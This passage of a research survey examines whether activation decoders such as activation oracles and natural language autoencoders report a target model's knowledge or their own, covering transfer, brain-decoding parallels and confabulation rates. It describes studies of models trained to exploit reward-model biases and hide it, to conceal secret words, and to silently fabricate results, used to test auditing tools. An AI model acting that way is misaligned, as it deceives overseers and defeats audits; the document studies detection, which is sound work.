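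The decoder may also have scored zero on the smaller fantasy set because it had to write out a word it had never seen. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes several outcomes that an exact-match score treats as the same failure. The concept may be missing from the activation. If it is present, the oracle may give the right word some probability but write another, or it may write a close associate. Having the decoder choose among listed answers would be a fairer test. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that scoring listed candidates was more accurate than free text on secret-word tasks for all four oracles they tried.

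One of the paper's experiments suggests that some of the target's knowledge can reach the decoder's answer. The target read a description of a person that ended with "Their name is", and Patchscopes was used to decode the name from the target's activations. The decoder had learned the original facts, so its own knowledge would produce a name that was wrong under the shuffled facts. When the target had also learned the original facts, the decoder never gave any part of the name that was correct under the shuffled facts. When the target had been trained on the shuffled facts, the decoder did so 14% of the time in the last two layers tested. The decoder was the same in both cases, so the improvement presumably came from the target. But this is an easy case, because activations in the last layers mostly encode the word the model is about to write, which here is the person's first name.

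### Facts that only the target has learned

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles in the condition where both of Li and colleagues' decoders had scored zero. They trained each oracle on activations from an original model, then used it on a fine-tuned copy without training the oracle further, so it couldn't have learned the new facts from its own training.

They built their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people and 500 texts about each. As before, the target read only "My name is" and a name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained decoder to about 14% with a fully trained oracle, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. Many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so repeating one would score about 3% to 5%. An oracle that has learned to give short, common answers could score somewhat higher without reading anything from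 the activations. The same oracle should therefore also read the model from before fine-tuning, to show how much of the 14% comes from the new facts.

The low scores may partly reflect how the targets stored what they learned. The targets correctly answered more than 80% of open questions like "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where chance is 50%. On the yes/no questions, the oracles for Qwen and Llama did better than the fine-tuned targets. If that advantage came from the activations, the oracles were recovering information that the targets couldn't use to answer yes/no questions.

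The results on concealed information are stronger. An oracle named secret words in 21% of cases. It also identified the user's gender from the activations of models that had learned to assume one and deny doing so. It was right 97% of the time when it read activations from the whole prompt and 99.5% when it read only those from the last ten tokens. In both tasks, 90% of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, included so that the secret wouldn't leave an unnaturally obvious trace.

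A third task is less informative about the source of knowledge. The secret was an instruction written in base64, a standard text encoding, in the prompt, and the oracle recovered it 59% of the time. A capable decoder might recover the encoded text and decode it itself, so success doesn't require knowledge that only the target has.

Karvonen and colleagues also had an oracle read the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. One target had learned to give risky financial advice. When the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the oracle's output still pointed towards finance. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training would explain this, so the topic most likely came from what fine-tuning had changed in the target.

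The secret-word experiments by Torrielli and colleagues and Blasi Núñez and colleagues extend this to NLAs that were also trained only on the original model. A decoder's tendency to produce certain words can still inflate such results. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that "book" appeared in at least one of four descriptions for 40% of the activations from Qwen models with other secret words. They say this explains the unusually high scores for "book" and "song". Most other secret words rarely appeared for models with a different secret.

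These successes are compatible with the zero scores on the fantasy version of PersonaQA. Every decoder has already learned the word "moon", so it only has to detect that the word is relevant to this target. Representing the secret also helps the target respond when a user demands to hear it, whereas representing a favourite sport does little to help it process the words "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

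### An audit by a copy of the audited model

The most ambitious test of an NLA in an audit doesn't establish whether the knowledge in its answers came from the target model or the decoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training texts included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

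An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, the agent had to show in its report that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, but the researchers had not reliably seen agents do so with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

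However, the team had initialized the NLA from the misaligned model. The NLA's training texts never mentioned the fictional study, but the verbalizer's weights already contained what the misaligned model had learned about it. The researchers acknowledge this "implicit knowledge". The activation might have encoded only chocolate, and the verbalizer might have added the study from its own weights.

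This also makes the comparison with sparse autoencoders uneven. The sparse autoencoder in the experiment had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. It wasn't initialized from a language model's weights, so it had no stored account of the study.

Some evidence suggests that the activations mattered. The mentions of reward models came from an NLA trained on activations from just before the middle of the network, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and the earlier study hadn't found the feature at later layers either. A verbalizer that recited the study regardless of its input wouldn't show this pattern. But the activations at the earlier layer might only have contained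 a better cue for the verbalizer to recall the study.

Whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. If the verbalizer describes the study using knowledge in the weights it inherited from the audited model, the auditor still learns that the audited model was trained on material about the study, which is close to what the report had to establish. But the description doesn't show that the audited model's activation represented reward models when it wrote the recipe, because knowledge stored in the weights isn't evidence about what a particular activation represents.

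### Separating the two sources

Two more runs would complete the comparison. In the first, an NLA initialized from Haiku 3.5 as it was before training on the fictional documents would describe the misaligned model's activations. If its descriptions named the Oxford study, that information would have to come from the activations. A general remark about biased reward models would be weaker evidence, because any recent language model may have been trained on text about them. In the second run, the NLA initialized from the misaligned model would describe the earlier Haiku 3.5's activations on the same recipe. If the study still appeared in the descriptions, the verbalizer would be the source.

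The main text of the paper reports neither run. The first run looks feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. The secret-word experiments already use this design, but a single word is much simpler than knowledge about a study and its relation to the model's own behaviour. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* has the same gap. Its verbalizer also starts from the same base model as the target, and the paper says it doesn't separate their shared knowledge.

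A high FVE can't replace these runs, because a verbalizer's starting point can strongly influence its descriptions without much effect on reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start used entirely implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of their statements were still implausible, yet they reconstructed activations almost as accurately as NLAs with a plausible warm start.

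Outside researchers could run the full comparison on a public model. Anthropic has released a replication of the misaligned model based on Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data. Karvonen and colleagues have trained an activation oracle on the original Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the misaligned version without further training. To see what happens when the decoder has also learned about the study, researchers could train a second oracle starting from the misaligned version and have both oracles read both models.

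When retraining the target isn't possible, Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the target and the decoder already answer differently when given the same text. The auditor then checks whether the decoder's answer changes towards the target's when the decoder receives the target's activations.

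## Does a decoder that works on one model or dataset work on another?

To test whether a decoder reports its own knowledge or that of the model it reads, researchers often use it on a model it wasn't trained on, such as a fine-tuned copy of the original. If the decoder scores low, the copy may lack the fact being tested, or the decoder may be misreading the copy's activations. The same uncertainty arises when a developer updates a model, or when an auditor switches from short chats to legal documents. Researchers who decode brain activity met this problem early because brains differ from person to person.

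### Moving a decoder between brains

The 2023 fMRI decoder needed many hours of recordings from the person whose brain it would later read, and it did not work on other people. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, reused decoders by converting one person's brain activity into another's. They scanned three people and treated each in turn as the new person, with the other two as references:

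1. Each reference participant listens to 10 hours of stories, and the researchers train a decoder on the recordings.
2. All three people take in the same stories or silent films. From these recordings, linear models learn to predict each voxel in a reference brain from the new person's voxels.
3. The new person listens to a different story. The linear models convert the recording into the activity expected in each reference brain, and the reference decoders turn the result into text.

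With 70 minutes of alignment data, the decoded text scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance if the alignment used stories and 8.3 if it used silent films. A decoder trained on 10 hours of the new person's own recordings scored 15.3, but transfer did better than a new decoder trained on the same small amount of data. Because the films contained no speech, the alignment presumably relied on something that seeing and hearing share, such as the meaning of a scene. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* extends the approach to encoding models, which predict brain activity from text.

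Transferring a decoder to a new person still requires recordings from that person, who has to cooperate. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that collecting more data per person improved decoding more than adding people did, although it limits this conclusion to datasets like its own, which has eight people and 13.5 hours of data from each.

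### People and texts that appear in both training and test

A test on new people or new texts is informative only if they don't appear in the training data. In many brain datasets, several people listen to the same stories. If researchers put some people in the training set and others in the test set, the same stories appear in both, and a decoder can memorize them.

*Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured two kinds of leakage from the test set into the training set. Brain-signal leakage means recordings from the same person appear in both sets, and text leakage means the same text appears in both. The table gives the rates of both kinds of leakage for five existing ways of splitting an fMRI dataset, along with the BLEU scores of one version of the UniCoRN decoder. All figures are percentages.

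| How researchers split the data | Brain-signal leakage | Text leakage | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By person | 0 | 100 | 55.5 | 27.6 |
| By story | 9.7 | 0 | 25.9 | 1.7 |
| Random scans from the whole dataset | 12.5 | 100 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| Random scans within each story | 12.8 | 99.8 | 66.6 | 39.0 |
| Consecutive scans within each story | 12.3 | 9.3 | 32.2 | 2.5 |

The scores closely follow text leakage, and so do the gains from extra training. Going from 20 to 30 passes through the data raised BLEU-1 from 50.2 to 55.5 with the split by person, but left it at 25.9 with the split by story. More passes help a decoder memorise old stories without helping it with new ones.

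Yin and colleagues propose a split that holds out both people and texts. They link each text to one person who heard it, divide the people into training, validation and test groups, and put each text in the same group as its person. They then keep every recording whose person and text are in the same group and discard the rest. This can lose a lot of data. If everyone had heard every text and researchers divided both people and texts 8:1:1, 64% of the recordings would go into training, 1% each into validation and testing, and 34% would be discarded.

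Good results on new texts don't show that a decoder can read the activations of any model other than its original target. Testing it on a fine-tuned copy of that model doesn't show that it can handle new texts if the test reuses texts from training. To support a claim about both, the test set must pair a new model with new texts.

### When the training examples fall into a few categories

Even without exact repeats, a test can be too similar to the training data. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two decoders that reconstruct pictures from fMRI. One was BrainDiffuser, which also featured in the BrainBits experiments. In both decoders, a linear regression converts brain activity into a list of image features, and a generator turns the features into a picture. For new brain activity, the regression predicts

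ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training images, and the weights m depend on how the new recording relates to the training recordings. Whatever the brain activity, the prediction is a mixture of training features. Suppose the training images form two tight clusters, of giraffes and aeroplanes. Then all predictions lie close to the line through the two clusters, even if the person is looking at a teapot. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. The generator hides the problem because it turns the prediction into a realistic picture with invented details.

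Both decoders use a dataset with about 30,000 recordings per person, but its images form only about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" can describe most of them. The test images come from the same clusters. To see what happens with an unfamiliar category, the researchers removed one cluster at a time from the training data and checked whether predictions for that cluster's images were still closer to it than to any other cluster. Accuracy was often 0%, compared with 2.5% for random choice.

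A common measure failed to reveal this. In pairwise identification, a prediction counts as correct if it resembles the true image more than it resembles another test image. The decoders often beat chance on this measure even for clusters missing from training. Shirakawa and colleagues calculate the expected score for a decoder that can't tell images in the same category apart:

accuracy = (1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q

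Here k is the number of equally common categories, and q is the accuracy when the two images come from different categories. A decoder that recovers only the category, but always gets it right, scores 75% with two categories and almost 99% with 40.

The researchers then tried both decoders on another dataset, whose training set contained none of the test categories. The pictures still looked realistic but matched the originals much less closely, and the decoders produced realistic scenes even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape. An older, simpler method that used features from an image-recognition network instead of features based on captions gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets, so poor recordings can't explain the mismatch.

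In simulations, increasing the number of clusters in the training data, while keeping the amount of data fixed, raised accuracy on a new cluster from zero to the level of clusters seen in training. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the training data had to cover each direction but not every combination of directions.

Brain data are expensive, so it is important to know when a small dataset is enough. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2026), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, analysed this in terms of the number of training samples per feature dimension. When that ratio is low, selecting a few relevant voxels for each feature can reduce the error, provided that each feature depends on only a few voxels. They also offer a way to diagnose output dimension collapse without brain activity, since the training features alone determine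 which mixtures the regression can produce.

The formula above doesn't apply directly to activation decoders because they are not linear regressions, but Shirakawa and colleagues warn that more flexible models may be even more prone to collapse. The activation oracle that kept answering "10" or "12" to calculations with quite different results may be an example of such collapse, though nobody has traced those answers to its training data.

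More varied training data seems to help oracles. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each. One contained only persona questions and yes/no questions, while 60% of the examples in the other were about predicting nearby text. Oracles trained on the more varied set did better on most tests, even though it had fewer questions and answers, and training on the full set of a million examples gave the best results overall.

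### A different model family

The numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning across models, since each model learns its own way to encode information. Li and colleagues tested whether a decoder based on Ministral could learn to read Llama 3's activations. They trained it on those activations with LatentQA, then asked it the six kinds of factual question from their earlier comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Both decoders read layer 15 of Llama, and the last column shows Ministral's score when it read the text itself.

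| Task | Llama decoder | Ministral decoder | Ministral with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 78 | 0 | 85 |
| Food's country of origin | 30 | 8 | 45 |
| Athlete's position | 68 | 5 | 57 |
| Athlete's sport | 83 | 20 | 83 |
| Product's company | 66 | 5 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 42 | 8 | 67 |

Li and colleagues tried the Ministral decoder only at layer 15, so it might do better or worse at other layers. The Llama decoder could use the activations at layer 15, so they contained enough information. Ministral had also learned most of the currencies, but it had not learned to connect Llama's activations to that knowledge.

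This failure isn't evidence against the Llama decoder, because a decoder can be accurate for the model or person it was fitted to and useless for others, as the 2023 fMRI decoder was. The low scores count slightly in favour of the Llama decoder, since they suggest that a LatentQA decoder scores poorly on these questions when it can't interpret the activations and has to guess. A Llama model might guess better than Ministral, though, so a null model built on Llama would be a fairer comparison.

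*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows that decoding across families can work with more preparation. It uses an adapter, a small network that converts an activation into a series of vectors in the format of the decoder's token embeddings. First, the adapter learns from about 469,000 examples to make the decoder reproduce the input text, while the decoder stays fixed. Then the adapter and a small set of weights added to the decoder learn to answer questions about the text, using about 950,000 question and answer pairs. Each target model and each layer needs its own adapter.

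With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen decoder could decode activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. On Llama's activations it had a BERTScore of 0.369, compared with 0.379 for a Llama decoder trained in the same way. These scores are on a different scale from those in the brain studies, and Patchscopes and SelfIE scored below zero on it. Reusing the added weights from a decoder trained on Qwen's activations, and training only a new adapter for Llama, gave a score of 0.346, which means much of what the decoder had learned carried over.

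These results show that one model can recover what another has read, but not that it can report what the other has inferred. Both training stages and the test questions are about the input text, so an adapter that only reconstructs that text from activations could produce the same scores.

Some of the decoder's success also doesn't depend on activations. When the researchers kept the decoder's added weights but removed the adapter's output, the decoder still did much better than an untrained one on classification questions, because it had learned what kinds of answer to expect. It remained weak on specific facts and summaries, where performance depended mainly on the activations. A decoder that applies the same expectations to a new model or dataset will appear to transfer well on classification, whatever the activations contain.

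Decoder size also matters. From the same Llama activations, a Qwen decoder with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.323 and one with 14 billion scored 0.388. The larger decoder may extract more from the activations, or it may be better at guessing what a text probably said. To separate the two, researchers would have to run each decoder without activations as well and compare how much the activations raise each one's score.

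It is unclear whether a model is better than other models at decoding its own activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* finds that decoders based on the target model usually do slightly better than the shared Qwen decoder, but calls the two largely comparable. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could. A shared origin may matter more for questions about a model's computations, which that work studied, than for questions about its input text.

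Sometimes the test itself doesn't transfer. Bazzani and Mossing point out that their test for silent fabrication works only on models that sometimes fabricate results in the scenarios they built. If an NLA reports no fabrication in a model that never fabricates, we can't tell whether the NLA could detect it.

### Fine-tuned copies and later checkpoints

A fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so its activations should be easier for the original's decoder to read. The secret-word experiments support this, because oracles trained only on an original model could name words that its fine-tuned copies were concealing. The oracles could also read differences between two models' activations, although they had not been trained on such differences.

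Each copy in these experiments had learned one narrow behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues caution that commercial training changes a model in many more ways. Their results also don't measure how much accuracy the oracles lost. An oracle that names 21% of secret words clearly extracts some information, but it might have named more if it had been trained on the copy's own activations. Asking an oracle the same questions about the same texts in the original model and the copy would measure the loss directly, as long as the questions concern things that fine-tuning left unchanged.

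Research on probes suggests that such losses can be serious. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) applied probes trained on one model to updated versions of it. Most probes still worked nearly as well after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights often made probes unreliable, though the effect varied widely between probes. In many cases the information was still in the activations, but no longer in the direction that the probe measured.

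In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a more extreme version in very small models that were still in training. Probes that worked at one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. They also failed completely when moved to models trained with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

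The remedy was much like the one that Tang and Huth used for brains. Dingeto ran the same texts through both models, which gave about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted an affine map from one set to the other:

h ≈ A h′ + b

Here h is the activation in the model the probe came from, h′ is the activation for the same text in the other model, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Fitting A and b requires no labels, only activations from both models on the same texts. After conversion, the old probes worked as well as they had on their original models in all nine cases, three across checkpoints and six across random seeds. When A was restricted to rotations, conversion recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest required stretching or shrinking the activations along about 16 to 64 directions.

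Realignment works only if the new model's activations still contain the information. A simple check is to train a fresh linear probe on them. If the fresh probe succeeds where the old one fails, the encoding has changed. If it also fails, no affine map can make the old probe work, because an affine map followed by a linear probe is another linear probe.

Dingeto saw this kind of loss in Pythia-160M, a small public language model. An extra training objective had made certain words easy to read from its activations. After Dingeto dropped the objective and trained the model for 250 more steps, fresh probes picked the right word from 64 options only 32% of the time, down from 99%.

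Both studies tested probes, and a decoder that writes text may be more or less sensitive to drift. Drift would be harder to catch in a text decoder, though. Checking a probe against known answers reveals whether it has drifted, but a drifted NLA would probably still write fluent descriptions, and few of its statements can be checked against known answers. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* recommends retesting probes after any change to a model's weights, and the same precaution makes sense for text decoders.

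### Other layers and positions

Information moves and changes form as it passes through a model, so a decoder can give different answers at different layers without being wrong at any of them. Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA was trained on layer 24, but for six secret words, including "snow", "ship" and "moon", it revealed the word more reliably from an early layer it had not been trained on. An auditor who used only layer 24 would have missed some of the secrets.

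Some information is easier to decode from later layers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used a separate adapter for each layer of Qwen3-4B, and decoding generally improved from the early to the middle layers and was best in the middle-to-late layers. Dingeto took 316 facts that a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had stated wrongly and checked whether the logit lens ranked the true value among its top 50 words. It did so for 0.6% of the facts at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1% six layers later. The rate for a trained probe stayed at about 4% to 6% throughout. The later layers may have converted information that was already present into the form the model uses to predict its next word, which the logit lens can read.

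If a decoder leaves out a claim when it reads one layer, that is weak evidence that the target model lacks the information. Matching outputs from several layers don't independently confirm a claim, because each layer adds to the vector it receives from the previous one, and the decoder can make the same error at every layer.

Token position matters for similar reasons. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles generalised poorly if the activations for their yes/no questions always came from the same position during training, such as the token just before the end of the text, so they varied the position. A decoder tested at only one position could look much more reliable than it would be in an audit, where the relevant token can be anywhere.

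### Other kinds of text and question

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven sets of yes/no questions held out of training. For example, an oracle might use a single activation near the end of a text to decide whether a headline was about sport or whether a sentence was in a particular language. The trained oracles did better than untrained models, which performed close to chance. This is good evidence that oracles can handle new kinds of question, but all the questions were about properties of the input text. The researchers note that an oracle given activations from the whole text can solve many classification tasks by text inversion, which is one reason they relied more on single activations in training.

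*Universal Activation Verbalizer* used texts of at most 64 tokens and left long documents to future work. An auditor reading activations from a long programming session can't assume that its scores will hold there.

Training a decoder on a new kind of question can also make it worse at its original tasks. In the same paper, a decoder that could classify and summarise texts had a BERTScore of 0.314 on those tasks and 0.143 on factual questions. After further training on factual questions alone, it scored 0.366 on factual questions but only 0.195 on the original tasks. A decoder trained on all the tasks together scored 0.314 on the original tasks and 0.361 on factual questions. Test results from before such an update no longer apply to the decoder, even if the target model hasn't changed.

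## How many of the decoder's claims are false, and can a reader tell which?

Decoders get many details wrong even on the models they were trained on. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a chronicle called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text never mentioned. A specific, plausible claim that the evidence doesn't support is called a confabulation. Researchers measure how common confabulations are by checking each claim in a description against the target model's input text.

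### Checking one claim at a time

Lek and colleagues adapted their procedure from tools that check facts in long machine-written texts. A judge model receives the description and the source text, up to the token whose activation the NLA described. It then works as follows:

1. Split the description into atomic claims, each of which states one thing.
2. Set aside predictions about later text and claims about the target model's hidden computation, because the source can't settle them.
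3. Label each remaining claim as supported if the source states or implies it, contradicted if the source is incompatible with it, and unsupported otherwise.
4. Quote the exact words in the source that justify each "supported" or "contradicted" label.

The share of claims that fail is called the assertion risk:

assertion risk = (contradicted + unsupported) / (supported + contradicted + unsupported)

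Suppose an NLA describes an activation from the warfarin conversation, and the judge finds five claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The user asks about a relative's medicines | Supported |
| The relative is the user's mother | Contradicted |
| A dentist prescribed metronidazole | Supported |
| The relative has an irregular heartbeat | Unsupported |
| The model is about to warn about bleeding | Not assessed |

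Two of the four assessed claims fail, so the assertion risk is 50%. The claim about the heartbeat could be true, since doctors often prescribe warfarin for that condition, but the conversation doesn't mention it. Assertion risk therefore measures the share of claims that lack support, which can be higher than the share that are false.

The rate of false claims also depends on how the judge splits the text into claims. A judge could count "The user's mother takes warfarin" as one contradicted claim, or as two claims, one supported (a relative takes warfarin) and one contradicted (that relative is the user's mother). Rates are comparable only if they come from the same judge with the same instructions.

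Bazzani and Mossing instead measure claim accuracy, the share of correct claims among those their judge grades as correct or incorrect. If the judge left the heartbeat claim ungraded, the same description would have a claim accuracy of 67%.

### Rates for four released NLAs

Lek and colleagues scored four NLAs that Anthropic released, using 1,344 texts from 12 classification datasets. They also had a judge answer a question about each text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone. In a separate test with 500 documents, the judge had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options. All figures in the table are percentages. "Tokens in failed claims" is the share of the description taken up by unsupported or contradicted claims.

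| Target model | Assertion risk | Tokens in failed claims | Classification questions right | Continuations right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 67.5 | 84.7 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 55.4 | 85.7 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 56.9 | 82.7 | 99.0 |

Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs on three models with the same method, and these had assertion risks between 78% and 84%. Their NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a risk of 83.7%, about 9 points lower than the released NLA for the same model. Since two NLAs for one model can differ this much, the lower rates for the larger models in the table may not be due to size.

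### How a mostly wrong description can still be useful

One of the source texts reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". An NLA's description of this text included the words "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis" and two more names, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The judge marked the invented names as contradicted. But someone who read only the description could still tell that the text was in the present tense and gave a man's real name. Most of the classification questions are about general properties like these. The description would help much less with a question about whether the text contains the name "Grizzell", although two of the invented surnames have a similar ending.

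Assertion risk gives every claim the same weight. If a description makes two correct general claims and gets six names wrong, its assertion risk is 75%, but the judge may need only the two correct claims to answer correctly. The questions are also multiple choice, with 2 to 14 options, so the judge can get some right by guessing. Picking one continuation out of ten probably requires little more than the subject and the last few words.

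*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether descriptions help when the details matter. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, such as what the user asked for, and eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. A judge then tried to pick out the true account using only an NLA's description of an activation from the conversation. After adjustment for how well the judge did with a description from a different conversation, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When the judge read the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%, so the task was not too hard. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better than the NLA, at 19%, but it received only the general request "Describe this text."

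Recognising the conversation was much easier. When the false accounts described other conversations, the methods that used the Qwen NLA scored 58% to 74%. An auditor could therefore often use a description to identify which of many conversations it came from, but couldn't rely on it to tell whether the patient was the user's mother or father.

### Could the judge be wrong?

The language models used as judges make mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, is generally reliable but sometimes puts claims in the wrong category. Bauer and colleagues found it hard to get a language model to correctly label an oracle's answers as good or bad, even with explicit criteria.

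Let f be the true share of claims that lack support. The judge wrongly fails a supported claim with probability a and wrongly passes an unsupported one with probability m. The measured rate is then

measured rate = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a

Judge error is unlikely to explain the high rates of unsupported claims. If only 50% of the claims lacked support, a judge that caught all of them would also have to fail 52% of the supported claims to produce a measured rate of 76%. Errors can also make the measured rate too low. If the judge missed 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly failed 10% of supported ones, a measured rate of 76% would mean a true rate of about 83%.

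Researchers can estimate a and m by having people label a sample of claims. The quotations speed up labeling for supported and contradicted claims, but for an unsupported claim the labeler has to search the whole source for evidence the judge missed.

### True claims that the text doesn't support

A judge that sees only the source text can also reject a claim that is right about the target model. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 answered a user in Russian, the decoder claimed that the user was a native Russian speaker. The prompt contained little evidence for this, so a judge would probably have labelled the claim unsupported. Assertion risk would then have counted it as an error, even though it led researchers to the faulty training data.

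The source may also support a claim about something the target model never represented at that position, if the decoder inferred it from other information.

Lek and colleagues leave out explicit claims about the model's computation to avoid penalising them, so their rates don't measure how often these claims are wrong. Auditors often care about these claims most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that errors about the text raise similar concerns about claims that nobody can check. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* quotes another evaluation that found a contradicted claim in nearly every NLA description. The researchers who ran that evaluation had little confidence in the unverifiable claims.

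This is a sensible default, because the same verbalizer writes both kinds of claim and its training doesn't check either for truth. But it is an extrapolation, so the error rate for claims about the model's internal state could be higher or lower than 76% to 93%.

Independent evidence for an internal state may also confirm only part of a decoder's description of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the experiments on whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests support the existence of that state but don't test the NLA's description of it. An NLA could be right that the model suspects a test but wrong about what made it suspicious.

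### Themes are more reliable than details

To find out which claims deserve more trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had the judge rate how specific each claim was. For example, "the text is about historical records of the Joseon dynasty" is a claim about a theme, "the text mentions a figure named Jungjong" is a claim about an entity, and an alleged quotation is a claim about a detail. The judge accepted about 64% of claims about themes, 28% about entities and 24% about details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

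Themes are therefore a better guide than details, but about a third of them failed too.

One likely reason is that details are hard to read from activations. Dingeto tried to recover specific facts about the input from single activations of Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer the model's public NLA reads, the score was only about 6% after adjustment for chance, and it was no better at any other layer from 16 to 27. Scores for the gist were as high as 50%. This comparison favours the gist, because Dingeto read it from activations averaged over many positions. A verbalizer may also extract details that simpler methods miss.

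The warm start may make the problem worse. The prompt for the Claude-written summaries encouraged specific examples from the text, but the verbalizer never receives that text. If it has learned that a good description contains a name or quotation but can't recover the right one, it has to guess.

### Claims that recur are more likely to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. An invented name tends to change from one description to the next, whereas information present in several activations can appear each time.

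Recurring claims may be true more often partly because they are less specific. Ten descriptions of the same passage will probably agree on its theme even if every detail differs, so the claims that recur will tend to be about the theme. Comparing recurring details with details that appear only once would show whether recurrence is a sign of accuracy among equally specific claims. A verbalizer can also repeat the same mistake across neighbouring activations, because they contain much of the same information.

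The researchers tested both signs of reliability only on claims about the input text, which an auditor could check directly. For claims about the target model's internal state, an auditor who trusted only recurring claims could dismiss a correct one. Bazzani and Mossing found that when a model had a secret word, descriptions of its activations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. When a model fabricated a result, descriptions were about equally likely to mention it throughout the fabricated passage, so recurrence would work better there.

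### Asking an oracle several times

Researchers can also check whether repeated answers about the same activations agree. In the secret-word test by Bauer and colleagues, requiring eight of ten attempts to agree raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that requirement.

On 1,000 cases, the unfiltered oracle would give about 466 right answers and 534 wrong ones. The filter would leave about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, removing nearly all the errors but also about 60% of the right answers. A lower threshold keeps more answers but also keeps more errors. The method needs no extra training, but it takes ten times as many runs.

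Consensus sampling suits secret words because a program can easily check whether two one-word answers match. With longer descriptions, a judge would have to decide whether differently worded claims mean the same thing, which adds another source of error.

An oracle's answers can also agree because it gives the same answer whatever the activations contain, such as always answering "No". To check for this, an auditor should ask the same question about a model that has no secret word and see whether the oracle's answers still agree.

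Bauer and colleagues found that giving the oracle more activations also reduced confabulation, roughly in proportion to the number of activations. Some of this improvement may come from text inversion.

### Rewarding true claims

Both methods leave the decoder unchanged. Bazzani and Mossing instead trained an NLA to make fewer false claims. After 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, they continued for 50 more with an extra reward from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge saw the source text and four continuations sampled from the target model, then gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The new reward was

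reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

so the extra term ranged from −β to +β. The researchers set β so that it accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Specific, correct claims earned the most credit, false claims cost heavily, and vague claims earned almost nothing.

The short extra phase substantially improved claim accuracy. The NLA also reported injected concepts less often and became slightly vaguer, with its vagueness score from Opus 4.8 rising from 3.2 to 3.6. Since Opus 4.8 both gave the reward and measured the improvement, the NLA may partly have learned to make claims that Opus accepts. Having a different model or people judge the claims could check this.

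The judge was instructed not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state, so the extra training did not directly optimize those claims for accuracy. The training may even make them harder to assess, because it removes many of the obvious errors about the text that help readers recognize an unreliable description.

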